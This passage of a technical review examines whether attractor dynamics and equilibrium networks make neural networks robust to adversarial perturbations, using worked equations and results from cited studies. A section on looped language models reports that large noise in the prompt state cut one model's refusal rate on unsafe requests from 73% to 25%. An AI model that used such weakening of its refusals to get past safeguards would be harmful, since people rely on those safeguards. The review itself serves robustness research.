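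In another task, the network had to respond after a set delay, with continuous noise in every unit. It could learn a delay of five seconds but not six. On average, the longest usable delay was about five times as long with this training method as with two other methods.

These disturbances included an input pulse, unlike those in the tests that altered the hidden state directly. But the pulse reached the units through random connections, and nobody searched for the most damaging pulse. The stability was also local. Trajectories diverged again after the trained period, which lasted 2.25 seconds in one example, and untrained trajectories remained chaotic. The network therefore corrects a disturbance only if the disturbed state stays within the region that training made stable.

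Later work applied the method to changing sensory input. In *Encoding Sensory and Motor Patterns as Time-Invariant Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks*, a trained network recognized digits spoken at different speeds and wrote them out. Chaotic networks remain a disputed model of timing in the brain. *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing* points out that they are sensitive to noise and hard to calibrate and control, so they are poorly suited to tasks that require quick adjustment.

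### The boundary between two basins

The differential equation

dx/dt = x − x³

has two attractors, at 1 and −1. It also has a resting state at 0, but any displacement from 0 grows. Every positive starting state ends at 1 and every negative one at −1. With the starting state x₀, the solution is

x(t) = x₀e^t / √(1 + x₀²(e^{2t} − 1))

which gives these gaps between pairs of trajectories:

| Time | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
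| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts at 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0043 | 0.00008 | 0.0000015 |
| Starts at −0.01 and 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 1.94 |

The difference between the first two points disappears because both lie in the same basin. The second two lie on opposite sides of the boundary at 0, so their difference grows from 0.02 to 2.

In any continuous system with several attractors, the long-run state has no finite Lipschitz constant across the whole space. If a starting state leads to an attractor, all sufficiently close starting states lead there too. A line from one basin to another therefore has a first point outside the first basin. That point cannot belong to another basin, because the points just before it would then belong to that basin too. So it lies on a boundary, and starting states on either side of a boundary can be as close together as we like and still end a fixed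 distance apart.

What matters for robustness is how far real inputs lie from a boundary. The speed of convergence near the attractor doesn't determine this distance. In dx/dt = x − x³, small displacements from 1 decay at rate 2. They decay at the same rate in

dx/dt = −2.5(x + 1)(x − 0.6)(x − 1)

but here the boundary is at 0.6. An attacker must move a start at 0.7 by 0.7 to change its outcome in the first system, and by only 0.1 in the second. A Lyapunov exponent measured at the attractor would be −2 in both.

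An attractor also doesn't automatically make a label more robust. In the first system, the sign of the starting state determines the sign of the final state, so thresholding the input directly would give the same labels and the same robust accuracy. The dynamics help only if they give the basins a better shape than a simpler classifier's decision regions, or if they remove noise that arrives during the computation.

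Adding an input u to the equation, dx/dt = x − x³ + u, shows the effect of a perturbation that arrives later. If the state is at 1 and an attacker holds u at −0.3, the state moves to about 0.79 and returns to 1 when the attack stops. At u = −0.4, the positive resting state no longer exists, so the state crosses to the negative side and stays there after the attack ends. The positive resting state disappears when the size of the push exceeds 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. This threshold can be far smaller in other networks, such as 0.0007 in the tanh(1.01x_t + u_t) example discussed earlier. The attractor therefore erases the effect of a weak push but makes the effect of a strong one permanent, whereas in a contracting network the effects of both would eventually fade.

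### Why gradients mislead inside a basin

For the system without input, the derivative of the state at time T with respect to the starting state is

e^T / (1 + x₀²(e^{2T} − 1))^{3/2}

At x₀ = 0.7, the gradient is about 0.00013 for T = 5 and 0.000000006 for T = 10. At the boundary, it is 148 for T = 5 and about 22,000 for T = 10. The longer the system runs, the flatter the output becomes inside each basin and the steeper it becomes at the boundary. But moving the start from 0.7 to −0.1 always changes the outcome, however small the gradient at 0.7 is.

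This is a natural source of gradient masking. After about 60 time units, the gradient at 0.7 is exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

An attack can fail even when the computer represents the gradient accurately. Suppose we add a second state value that decays, dy/dt = −y, and let the sign of x + y at T = 5 decide the label. From the start (0.7, 0), the output is about 50 times as sensitive to y as to x, because displacements in y decay more slowly. If the attacker may move the start by a total distance of 0.8, PGD with ordinary gradient steps uses nearly all of that distance to change y, so the output stays near 0.99 and the attack fails. Reducing x by 0.8 would have flipped the label. The gradient points in the direction where displacements decay most slowly, which need not be the direction of the nearest decision boundary.

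If the limit of 0.8 applied to each value separately, an attack using only the sign of each gradient entry would succeed, because it would change both values by the full 0.8. Random restarts and gradient-free searches can also help, since they test points farther away. A robustness claim for an attractor network therefore needs to be tested with both large steps across the permitted range and small gradient steps from the original input.

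### Dense associative memory

The energy of a Hopfield network depends on the squared overlap with each stored pattern. A dense associative memory uses a higher power n, so the best match counts for much more than the others. If a state has overlaps of 0.6 and 0.3 with two patterns, the first contributes four times as much as the second when n = 2, eight times when n = 3, and about a billion times when n = 30. The higher power reduces interference between patterns and raises the number the network can store from about N to about N^{n−1}.

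Larger capacity doesn't remove the boundaries between basins. Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, measured them for n = 3 by flipping randomly chosen units and checking whether the network recovered the pattern. The results are averages over networks of 200, 400 and 600 units:

| Units flipped | 33% | 35% | 38% | 40% | 45% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
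| Recovery with 0.005N² patterns | 99% | 94% | 81% | 48% | 1% |
| Recovery with 0.02N² patterns | 68% | 49% | 11% | 2% | 0% |

The basins were smaller with four times as many patterns. The transition also became sharper in larger networks. At 38% damage and with the smaller number of patterns, recovery was 53% with 200 units and 100% with 600.

Gaikwad then let an adversary damage the state repeatedly. A network of 500 units storing 1,250 patterns began with 20% of its units wrong. In each of ten rounds, the adversary flipped a fixed percentage of the 500 units, choosing only correct ones, and the network then updated every unit once. The network always recovered when the adversary flipped 12% or less per round, about half the time at roughly 16%, and never at 19% or more. A 16% attack leaves 36% of the units wrong in the first round before any correction, close to the 40% limit for random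 damage at this load.

An adversary that flipped the units with the weakest support from the rest of the network had the same halfway point as a weaker adversary. Gaikwad concludes that the basin boundary was the limiting factor rather than the attacker's strategy. That is plausible for random patterns, but the comparison is narrow because even the weaker adversary favored vulnerable units, and neither searched for the best combination of flips.

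The boundaries can be much closer with real data. When Gaikwad made some of the stored patterns partly alike and flipped 20% of the units, recovery fell from 98% with 500 patterns to zero with 2,500, while recovery of random patterns stayed at 100%. For 100 black-and-white versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, recovery was 53% whether the damage was 10% or 30%. In many cases, the stored image was apparently not an attractor, so the network could not recover it even from slight damage.

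*Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2017) makes the best-known claim of adversarial robustness in this area. Krotov and Hopfield trained four classifiers of handwritten MNIST digits, with n = 2, 3, 20 and 30, each with 2,000 learned memories. All four misclassified 1.4% to 1.8% of the ordinary test images. To attack a model, they changed an image along the gradient toward the model's second-choice label and stopped one step beyond the decision boundary.

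The n = 30 model correctly classified 97% of the attack images made for the n = 2 and n = 3 models. However, each model misclassified almost 100% of the images made for itself, because the attack continued until the label changed. Attacks on low-power models therefore often fail to transfer to a high-power one, but the experiment doesn't measure how large a direct attack on the high-power model must be. The images at the decision boundary give indirect evidence of this. For n = 2 and 3, they looked like the original digit with faint speckles. For n = 30, they looked like a mixture of two digits, which suggests that the attack had to make larger and more meaningful changes. But Krotov and Hopfield judged this from examples and did not report robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation size.

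Other researchers are cautious about the result. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) stresses that high-power models remain vulnerable to adversarial examples made against them. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) says that the robustness claims for these memories lack empirical support. This criticism is fair for direct attacks but too harsh for transferred ones.

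The experiment is also weak evidence about attractor dynamics. The classifier held the pixels fixed and updated its ten label units only once, so no trajectory settled into an attractor. Any gain in robustness must have come from the shape of the energy function and the learned memories.

### Cleaning the state at every step

The strongest argument for attractors is that they can stop noise from accumulating. Suppose a network must remember +1 or −1 for 100 steps, and each step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without correction, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 1, so the final sign is wrong about 16% of the time. If an attractor resets the state to the nearer of the two values after every step, an error requires noise of more than ten standard deviations in a single step, which practically never happens. The reset also protects against an attacker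 who can change the state by at most 0.1 per step, but not against one who can change it by more than 1 in a single step.

Mozer, Kazakov and Lindsey (2018), in *State-Denoised Recurrent Neural Networks*, built this kind of correction into a trained network. Between inputs, a second network with symmetric weights processes the hidden state for several iterations and returns a cleaned version. Training alternates between the task and denoising. For denoising, Mozer and colleagues collect hidden states from training, add random noise to them, and train the second network to recover the originals. The denoising loss is the squared error after cleaning divided by the squared error before it, so 0 means all the noise was removed and 1 means no improvement.

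They feed the state to be cleaned into the second network at every iteration, because gradients would vanish if that state were used only as the starting point. The resting state therefore depends on the state fed in, as in the equilibrium networks of the next section, so cleaning does not necessarily remove all of the difference between two such states.

In one task, parity, the network read ten binary inputs and then had to report whether the number of ones was odd. Mozer and colleagues trained on 256 sequences. They tested on the other 768, and on the training sequences with noise of up to 0.1 added to each input. Over 100 repetitions, the network with denoised hidden states did better on both tests than an ordinary recurrent network. It also did better than a network with the same architecture but no denoising loss, so the extra layers alone don't explain the gain. Its hidden states were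 less varied, as one would expect if many of them had merged.

Merging states hurts performance when the differences between them matter. With too much noise in the denoising loss, states that should have stayed separate merged and performance fell. Another task, deciding whether ones or zeros were in the majority, requires the network to distinguish about twice as many states as there are inputs. On this task, cleaning helped on long sequences with input noise but not on new long sequences without it. Cleaning helped most in detecting symmetric strings of letters, where it reduced test errors by up to 70%.

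These experiments support the claim for small random noise. They include no adversarial perturbations and no comparison with a network trained with hidden-state noise but without attractors. Lim and colleagues found that training with such noise improves robustness by itself, so part of the benefit may come from the noise.

Deng, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcing Neural Network Stability with Attractor Dynamics*, used an attractor module that adds an energy term to a ResNet's loss during training and is removed afterward. They report more clearly structured internal representations and better generalization. But a network can get better at classifying new examples from the same source without moving its decision boundaries farther from the inputs an attacker would perturb.

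### Planting the attractors before training

Most training methods change the attractors and their basins together. Chicchi, Fanelli and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic versus stochastic dynamical classifiers*, fixed one resting state for each class in advance, so that training changed only the paths and the basins. Their network follows

dx_i/dt = −x_i + (1/√N) Σ A_ij f(x_j), with f(x) = x²/(c + x²)

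The input image is the starting state. A resting state x* is planted by making the vector with entries f(x*_i) an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ. Each entry of x* must then satisfy x = bx²/(c + x²), where b = λ/√N. The solutions are 0 and (b ± √(b² − 4c))/2, and any pattern made from these three values can represent a class. Training adjusts the remaining eigenvectors and eigenvalues of A.

A network with one unit, b = 1 and c = 0.16 has resting states at 0, 0.2 and 0.8. The states at 0 and 0.8 are attractors and 0.2 is the boundary between them, so inputs of 0.19 and 0.21 are assigned to different classes. In a larger network, the planted states remain resting states during training, but this choice of f doesn't guarantee that they are stable, so Chicchi and colleagues check their stability after training.

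Chicchi and colleagues also tested a version with random noise in the dynamics. The noise is strong while the state is far from the planted attractors and fades as the state approaches one. Adding this noise made the classifier more robust to corrupted images of letters and digits. The corruptions were random perturbations that nobody had optimized against the network, although the paper calls them "random adversarial attacks". Chicchi and colleagues leave targeted attacks as an open question. Testing them would take care, because noise in a classifier makes each gradient unreliable, so an attacker has to average over many runs.

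### k-contraction and Lurie networks

A contracting network cannot have more than one attractor, because contraction shrinks the distance between any two states. A weaker condition, k-contraction, requires only that k-dimensional volumes shrink. For k = 1 these volumes are lengths, which gives ordinary contraction. For k = 2 they are areas, and an area can shrink while stretching in one direction if it narrows fast enough in the other.

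The two-well equation becomes 2-contracting if we add a second state variable with dy/dt = −3y. Near the boundary, gaps in x grow at rate 1 while gaps in y shrink at rate 3, so areas shrink at rate 2, and they shrink faster elsewhere. The system still has two attractors, and trajectories starting at x = −0.01 and x = 0.01 still end 2 apart. So 2-contraction alone does not limit the effect of a change in the starting state.

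Richardson, Turner and Gunn (2025), in *Lurie Networks with Robust Convergent Dynamics*, apply this condition to a broad class of networks:

dx/dt = Ax + BΦ(Cx + b_y) + b_x

where Φ is a function such as tanh applied to each entry. For k = 1, their test requires every eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2 to be negative. For larger k, only the average of the k largest must be negative, so some directions may grow. B and C must also be small enough in relation to that average. In a system without changing inputs, 2-contraction guarantees that every bounded trajectory settles at a resting state, of which there may be several. With k = 3 and some further assumptions, it may instead settle into a repeating cycle. Richardson and colleagues also give a direct parameterization of these networks.

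They trained networks to predict the trajectories of small simulated systems from their starting states. One system was a Hopfield network with two attractors. They also tested the networks on starting states outside the training range, first without and then with added random noise. The table shows the mean squared error for the Hopfield system.

| Network | Without noise | With noise | Increase |
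| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lurie, 2-contracting | 0.056 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Lurie, unconstrained | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Lipschitz RNN | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Neural ODE | 1.09 | 1.63 | 0.54 |
| Contracting network of Kozachkov and colleagues | 2.38 | 7.97 | 5.59 |

The 2-contracting network was the most accurate under noise. But noise increased its error by the same amount as the unconstrained Lurie network's, so its advantage on this system came from a better fit, not lower sensitivity to noise. On a system with one resting state, noise added about 0.02 to the constrained network's error and 0.21 to the unconstrained one's. On a third system, noise added slightly more to the constrained network's error (1.05) than to the unconstrained one's (0.83).

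The ordinary contracting network did poorly at least partly because it can have only one resting state, so it cannot reproduce a system with two. An accurate model of such a system must also reproduce its sensitivity at the boundary between the two states. Richardson and colleagues used random noise and no adversarial search, and their guarantees don't cover inputs that change over time.

### Why continuous attractors drift

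Separate attractors suit a memory for a few distinct items. To remember a continuous quantity, such as an angle or a position, a network can use a continuous attractor, which is a line or ring of neighboring resting states. A simple example has two state variables, x and y, with dx/dt = 0 and dy/dt = −y. Every point with y = 0 is a resting state, and the value of x is the memory. A disturbance in y fades, but a disturbance in x remains because the new value of x is as stable as the old one.

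Noise therefore makes the stored value drift. If each step moves x by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01, the error has a standard deviation of 0.1 after 100 steps and 1 after 10,000. The average squared error grows in proportion to time. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) used this relationship to measure drift in 20-minute simulations of the brain's position-tracking cells. An attacker can do more damage by always pushing x in the same direction, since pushes of 0.01 per step move it by 1 after only 100 steps.

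Errors in the weights cause a second kind of drift. If dx/dt is −0.01x instead of 0, the line of resting states disappears and every memory slowly decays toward 0. Separate attractors are less fragile, since a small weight change only shifts them slightly. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) notes that ordinary gradient-based training is enough to destroy a continuous attractor. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) argues that the idea remains useful, because a slow path usually survives near the former line and preserves the memory for a limited time. *Continuous parameter working memory in a balanced chaotic neural network* (2015) points out that a readout may be able to compensate for predictable drift but cannot recover information lost to random drift.

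A designer can stop small drift by replacing the line with closely spaced attractors, but this makes the stored values less precise. The equation dx/dt = −sin(20πx), for example, has an attractor at every multiple of 0.1. A state stored at one of these multiples returns to it after any displacement of less than 0.05. The equation rounds any other value to the nearest multiple, so inputs of 0.049 and 0.051 end up 0.1 apart.

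## Networks that settle to an equilibrium for each input

In the attractor networks of the previous section, training fixes the resting states, and the input only determines which one the network reaches. A deep equilibrium model, the held case from the first section, has a separate resting state z* for every input x, which its one repeated layer f leaves unchanged:

z* = f(z*, x)

Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced these models in 2019. The models' main practical advantage is that training needs to store only z*, so memory use does not grow with the number of iterations. Implementations usually find z* with a general equation solver such as Broyden's method, which tends to need fewer steps than applying f repeatedly.

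Yang, Pang and Liu (2022), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, write that researchers expected these models to be robust because the equilibrium acts as a local attractor, so a small input perturbation should have little effect. Earlier experiments had already contradicted this expectation, which fails because the attractor itself moves when the input changes.

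### How far the equilibrium moves

Let the input change by a small amount dx and the equilibrium by dz*. The new equilibrium must satisfy the same equation as the old one, so

dz* = (∂f/∂z)dz* + (∂f/∂x)dx

Collecting the terms in dz* gives the sensitivity of the equilibrium:

dz*/dx = (I − ∂f/∂z)^(−1) ∂f/∂x

The factor ∂f/∂x is the response of a single iteration to the input, and the inverse matrix accounts for all the iterations together. If every eigenvalue of J = ∂f/∂z is below 1 in absolute value, the inverse equals the sum I + J + J² + …. The input change enters at every iteration. The term I corresponds to its most recent effect, J to its effect from one iteration earlier, and so on. Old contributions fade, but each iteration adds a new one. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proves that the sensitivity of the state after T iterations converges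 to this formula as T grows, so more iterations bring the response to a fixed value that need not be zero.

The one-number network z = tanh(0.9z + x) rests at 0 when x = 0. Each iteration shrinks the gap between two states by at least a tenth, so after 100 iterations the starting state has practically no influence. But the formula gives a sensitivity to x of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Raising x to 0.01 moves the resting state to about 0.097, and it stays there however long the network runs.

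With x = 1, the same network settles near 0.952, where the tanh curve is almost flat, and its sensitivity is only about 0.1. The response to a small perturbation therefore differs by a factor of 100 between two inputs, and low sensitivity at one input does not bound the effect of a larger change to that input.

If f contracts in the state with factor λ and has Lipschitz constant ℓ in the input, the equilibrium's sensitivity to the input is at most ℓ/(1 − λ). This is the same limit derived earlier for a streamed network under a persistent perturbation, and again the contraction factor alone does not determine the sensitivity.

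An equilibrium can even be insensitive to the input without being stable. In z = tanh(−5z + x) with x = 0, the equilibrium is 0, but each iteration magnifies a small displacement about fivefold, and the state ends up jumping between values near 1 and −1. The equilibrium's sensitivity to x is still only 1/6. An equation solver can find this equilibrium, and so can a damped iteration, which moves only part of the way toward f(z, x) at each step. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) proves that damped iteration with small enough steps converges to an equilibrium from nearby states whenever all eigenvalues of J there have real parts below 1. In the example, steps of one tenth shrink a small displacement to 0.4 of its size each time. Damping makes the equilibrium stable but doesn't change its position for any input, so the sensitivity remains 1/6.

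A network can also easily be stable but useless. Labovich points out that a contraction that does not depend on the input has perfect attraction but gives the same output for every input. Attacks on the input therefore cannot change the network's answer.

Feedforward networks give another reason why settling to a unique equilibrium cannot be enough for robustness. Manchester and colleagues show that any feedforward network can be written as an equilibrium network. The outputs of all L layers form one long vector z, and each part of z depends only on the part before it. After one iteration the first layer's values are correct, after two the second layer's are, and after L the whole vector is at its equilibrium, whatever the starting state and however large the weights. In this sense, every standard image classifier settles to a unique equilibrium, yet PGD attacks defeat most of them.

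### Monotone and Lipschitz-bounded networks

A general layer f may have several equilibria for one input, or none. Monotone equilibrium networks, which Winston and Kolter introduced in 2020, exclude both cases. The layer has the form z = σ(Wz + Ux + b), where the slope of σ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights must satisfy

vᵀ(I − W)v ≥ m‖v‖²

for some m > 0 and every vector v.

This condition also bounds the sensitivity. Let Δx be the difference between two inputs, Δz the difference between their equilibria, and Δa = WΔz + UΔx the difference in what σ receives. The slope limit implies Δzᵀ(Δa − Δz) ≥ 0, the same inequality as in the contraction proof for recurrent equilibrium networks. Substituting for Δa gives

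Δzᵀ(I − W)Δz ≤ ΔzᵀUΔx

The left side is at least m‖Δz‖², and the right side is at most ‖U‖‖Δz‖‖Δx‖. Therefore

‖Δz‖ ≤ (‖U‖/m)‖Δx‖

If the inputs are equal, Δz must be zero, so there cannot be two equilibria. In a one-number network, m is 1 − W. With U = 1, the bound is 10 for W = 0.9 and 1/6 for W = −5, which are the sensitivities found above. Unlike a test based on the size of W, the bound accounts for how negative feedback reduces sensitivity.

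Every monotone network therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant, but training can make that constant large by enlarging U or bringing m close to zero. Researchers have therefore had to calculate robustness guarantees separately. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) lists several attempts. Pabbaraju and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constants of monotone networks in 2021. In 2022, Wei and Kolter designed a version for interval bounds, which give each unit a range that contains its value under every permitted input. Yang and colleagues considered this work narrow because it restricts the form of the layer and its certification methods scale poorly.

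Revay, Wang and Manchester instead built the limit into the network. In their Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium networks, the equilibrium is unique if some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries makes

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ

positive definite. Choosing Λ = I gives the monotone condition, so the new condition admits more networks. To limit the gain as well, let the output be y = Cz plus a constant, and require that

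2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − (1/γ)CᵀC − (1/γ)ΛUUᵀΛ

is positive definite. Then ‖Δy‖ ≤ γ‖Δx‖ for every pair of inputs. The two added terms contain the readout weights C and the input weights U, which have no role in the condition for uniqueness.

The test can be tight when the network's state is a single number. The expression then becomes 2Λ(1 − W) − C²/γ − Λ²U²/γ. It is largest at Λ = γ(1 − W)/U², where it is positive exactly when γ > |CU|/(1 − W). With W = 0.9 and C = U = 1, the test accepts any γ above 10, and 10 is the true worst-case sensitivity. For larger networks, the smallest bound the test gives is usually somewhat above the true value.

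Manchester and colleagues compare Lipschitz-bounded networks on MNIST digits with a monotone network and a feedforward network trained to have large margins relative to its Lipschitz constant. A local search for the perturbation with the largest effect on each network found gains close to the guaranteed limits for the Lipschitz-bounded networks. Under adversarial perturbations of size 5, these networks could keep their error at about 15%, while the others reached 50% to 60%. If the size is a Euclidean length and pixel values run from 0 to 1, such a perturbation could shift every pixel by about 0.18. The Lipschitz bound had little effect on accuracy for clean digits, and even reduced the error compared with a version that guaranteed only a unique equilibrium.

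The monotone network's result is the most relevant to the claim because, like the Lipschitz-bounded networks, it had a guaranteed unique equilibrium for every input, yet it was about as vulnerable as the feedforward network. The two equilibrium designs differ in more than the gain limit, so the comparison isn't a perfect control, but a unique equilibrium clearly did not provide the protection seen in the Lipschitz-bounded networks.

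### Attacks on general equilibrium models

Yang and colleagues tested models without such guarantees on CIFAR-10 photographs. The attacker could change each color value by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. A normally trained model's accuracy fell from 92.53% on clean photographs to zero under ten steps of PGD.

The other models had adversarial training, and two problems with their gradients made them hard to evaluate. The first problem is that the solver can stop before it reaches an equilibrium. The sensitivity formula is valid only at an equilibrium, where z* = f(z*, x), so it gives a wrong gradient at any other state. In one model, the solver ran for eight iterations, and one more application of the layer would still have changed the state by over 75% of its size.

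| Attack on the model whose solver failed to converge | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 78.24% |
| PGD with the formula's gradient, 10 steps | 79.97% |
| PGD with the formula's gradient, 1,000 steps | 80.10% |
| PGD with an unrolled gradient, 10 steps | 37.07% |
| PGD with an unrolled gradient, 1,000 steps | 36.39% |
| Square, a gradient-free random search | 5.95% |

The ordinary PGD attack raised accuracy slightly, which is a plain sign of gradient masking, and 990 more steps didn't help. The unrolled gradient, computed by running a few more iterations from the final state and differentiating through them, exposed much of the vulnerability. The Square attack exposed far more. Using only the standard attack would have given a robust accuracy of about 80%, when the true figure is at most 6%.

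Yang and colleagues found two ways to restore convergence. One was to run more solver iterations during training, which slowed training down. The other was to train with the unrolled gradient, which reduced the relative error at the final state to 0.04 after only eight iterations.

The second problem remains even if the solver converges. The formula uses only the solver's final state, but a defender can read the label from an earlier one. In a model with 50 solver iterations, reading the label early raised accuracy under ordinary PGD from about 37% to about 74%. Yang and colleagues then estimated gradients at the intermediate states, either by updating an estimate alongside the solver or by unrolling a few iterations from an intermediate state. An attack with these gradients reduced the accuracy of the early readout to 12.44%.

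Their best defense classified inputs using the average of all states along the solver's path. They attacked it with every type of gradient they had developed and kept the lowest accuracy for each attack method. The table compares the two resulting models with adversarially trained feedforward networks of the same size, whose figures come from earlier published work.

| Model | Parameters | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
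| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Equilibrium model, large | 10 million | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| Equilibrium model, extra large | 48 million | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% |

Under AutoAttack, the smaller equilibrium model matched its feedforward counterpart and the larger one was about two points ahead. But AutoAttack, normally the stronger attack, reduced the equilibrium models' accuracy less than PGD did. Yang and colleagues attribute this to AutoAttack overfitting to the approximate gradients it receives. The lower figure in each row is therefore the better estimate of robust accuracy. By that measure, the feedforward networks lead 48.51% to 47.12% and 52.19% to 51.70%. They were also three to five points more accurate on clean photographs.

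Even this near-parity depended on averaging the states. When the same models classified from the final state alone, AutoAttack reduced their accuracy to 37.27% and 43.97%, which is 11 and 8 points below the feedforward networks. The state closest to equilibrium therefore gave less robust classifications than the average of the states leading to it. Part of the difference may arise because attacks on the average rely on estimated gradients, which makes them weaker. But Yang and colleagues also give a reason to expect a real effect, because the perturbed input distorts the state again at every iteration and early states are therefore less distorted than late ones. An early state's distortion includes only the first few terms of the sum I + J + J² + ….

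These results are from 2022, and later training methods may have improved the figures. They show that networks with stable equilibria were not measurably more robust than networks with ordinary layers when both were trained adversarially and the attacks were adapted to the model.

### Equilibrium propagation

*How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?* (Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favorable result for convolutional image classifiers in which each layer influences both the next layer and the previous one. An energy function similar to Hopfield's determines how the states evolve. The image stays fixed while the states settle, and a final layer predicts the label from the settled state.

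Equilibrium propagation, a training method that Scellier and Bengio proposed in 2017, lets such a network settle twice for each example, first freely and then with a weak force nudging the output toward the correct label. The method then updates each weight by comparing the two settled states, using only the activity of the units that the weight connects. It suits low-power hardware because it needs no separate backward pass. Mansingh and colleagues expected these networks to be naturally robust because of their attractors.

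They compared a settling network with four convolutional layers to an ordinary network of the same depth, adversarially trained versions of the ordinary network, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The attacks were PGD, AutoAttack, Square and Carlini-Wagner, another gradient-based method. For the settling network, the attacker differentiated directly through the iterations, avoiding the approximation that made ordinary attacks on deep equilibrium models unreliable. Including more iterations made the attack stronger, up to about 70 iterations, where its strength leveled off.

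| Mean accuracy over all attacks and strengths | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 43% | 33% |
| Vision transformer | 51% | 31% |
| Equilibrium propagation | 58% | 44% |
| Adversarial training, perturbations up to 0.5 | 60% | 45% |
| Adversarial training, perturbations up to 1.0 | 61% | 46% |

Without adversarial training, the settling network came within three points of the adversarially trained networks. It did best under natural corruptions such as noise, except for changes in contrast. The perturbations that fooled it also changed the images more meaningfully than those that fooled the other networks, which suggests that its decision boundaries follow image content more closely. The adversarially trained networks still did better under PGD and AutoAttack.

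The averages combine four attack methods and many perturbation sizes, so they don't give robust accuracy at any one size. High accuracy under weak attacks can offset low accuracy under strong ones. The Square attack is a useful check for gradient masking, but Mansingh and colleagues ran it on only 600 images per dataset.

The design also does not isolate the cause of any difference in robustness. The settling network differs from the ordinary one in its training method, feedback connections and dynamics, and the ordinary network also has normalization layers after each convolution. Training the same feedback network with ordinary backpropagation would help separate the effect of settling from that of the training method.

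### Looped transformers

Language models have renewed interest in repeated layers. Their standard design, the transformer, normally passes each token (a word or part of a word) through a stack of different layers. A looped transformer instead applies the same block of layers several times, which adds computation without adding weights. The prompt stays fixed while the loop runs, so the same question applies as for a deep equilibrium model, whether or not the state fully settles.

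*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of feeding the prompt into a looped model. Some models receive the prompt again at every iteration, which is the held case from the first section. In others, the prompt only sets the starting state. The paper adds random noise to the starting state at the last prompt position in eight models from four families.

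In the three models that re-read the prompt, noise 50 times as large as the state had little effect on how often answers were broken, fluent or refusals, although the exact wording varied. This is expected, since these models start from a random state and the noise did not alter the prompt. The result is strong evidence that the starting state has little lasting effect on the loop, but it does not test robustness to a changed prompt.

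In the five models that store the prompt only in the state, the same noise damages the prompt. Four of them gave intact answers with noise up to the size of the state, and the fifth with noise up to half that size. With noise twice as large as the state, one of the Ouro models still wrote fluent text but refused only 25% of unsafe requests instead of 73%. In most of the changed answers, it had misread the request or never answered it. With noise four times as large as the state, all five models produced broken or unrelated text. Settling made no visible difference. By the measure of Olszowiec and colleagues, the state settled for 93% to 96% of tokens in the larger basic Ouro model and 10% to 19% in the smaller one, but the output of both broke down at the same noise level.

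Labovich's theory helps explain why designers make these networks re-read the input. For almost all choices of weights, a loop without re-reading has only isolated equilibria, so the input can only select one of them. If the state converges to an attracting equilibrium, the gradient with respect to the input vanishes exponentially, as it does inside the basins described in the previous section. With re-reading, the equilibrium can vary smoothly with the input. In Labovich's experiments on chess, sudoku and running sums, the best models with re-reading beat the best models without it on problems harder than the training examples. This accuracy depends on the equilibrium responding to the input, and an attacker can exploit that response.

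Designers therefore avoid very strong contraction. Movahedi and colleagues multiply the state by a factor α between passes and add the input again. The loop contracts if α times the Lipschitz constant of the layers is below 1. They warn that excessive contraction severely limits what the model can compute, so they let training adjust α. The condition is then no longer guaranteed to hold, and for some inputs the state oscillates until damping stops it.

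Others use stability to make training reliable. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write each iteration as

h_{t+1} = Ah_t + Be + R(h_t, e)

where e is the processed prompt and R contains the nonlinear layers. They restrict A to a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1. An unconstrained model trained successfully at only the lowest of five learning rates, while Parcae trained at all five. But they leave B unconstrained, and a stable A does not prevent R from amplifying a perturbation. The restriction removes one cause of exploding states without limiting the gain from the prompt to the output, although normalizing e keeps its overall size under control.

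Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rectified Looped Transformer*, change how the output of one iteration becomes the state for the next. A standard loop replaces the old state x_k with the new output h_{k+1}. Their version mixes the two:

x_{k+1} = (1 − η_k)x_k + η_k h_{k+1}, with η_k = 1/(K − k)

With K = 8 iterations, the new output gets a weight of 1/8 at first, then 1/7, and so on up to 1. If the layers can magnify a difference between states by at most a factor L in each iteration, a standard loop can magnify it by up to L^K. The mixed loop can magnify it by at most the product of 1 + (L − 1)/j over j = 1, …, K. For L = 2 and K = 8, the two limits are 256 and 9. These are worst-case limits for a change in the starting state with the surrounding context fixed, and they still allow amplification.

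To test the design, Li and colleagues added fresh random noise to the output of every iteration, at half the output's typical size. The model's loss rose by 0.61 nats per token, compared with 2.86 for a standard loop. The probability given to the correct next token therefore fell on average by factors of about 1.8 and 17, respectively. The noise was not chosen to cause errors, and the text that the models read did not change.

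Much of the advantage comes directly from the mixing rule, which adds only an eighth of the first iteration's noise to the state, a seventh of the second's, and so on. The advantage was smaller when Li and colleagues added the noise after mixing.

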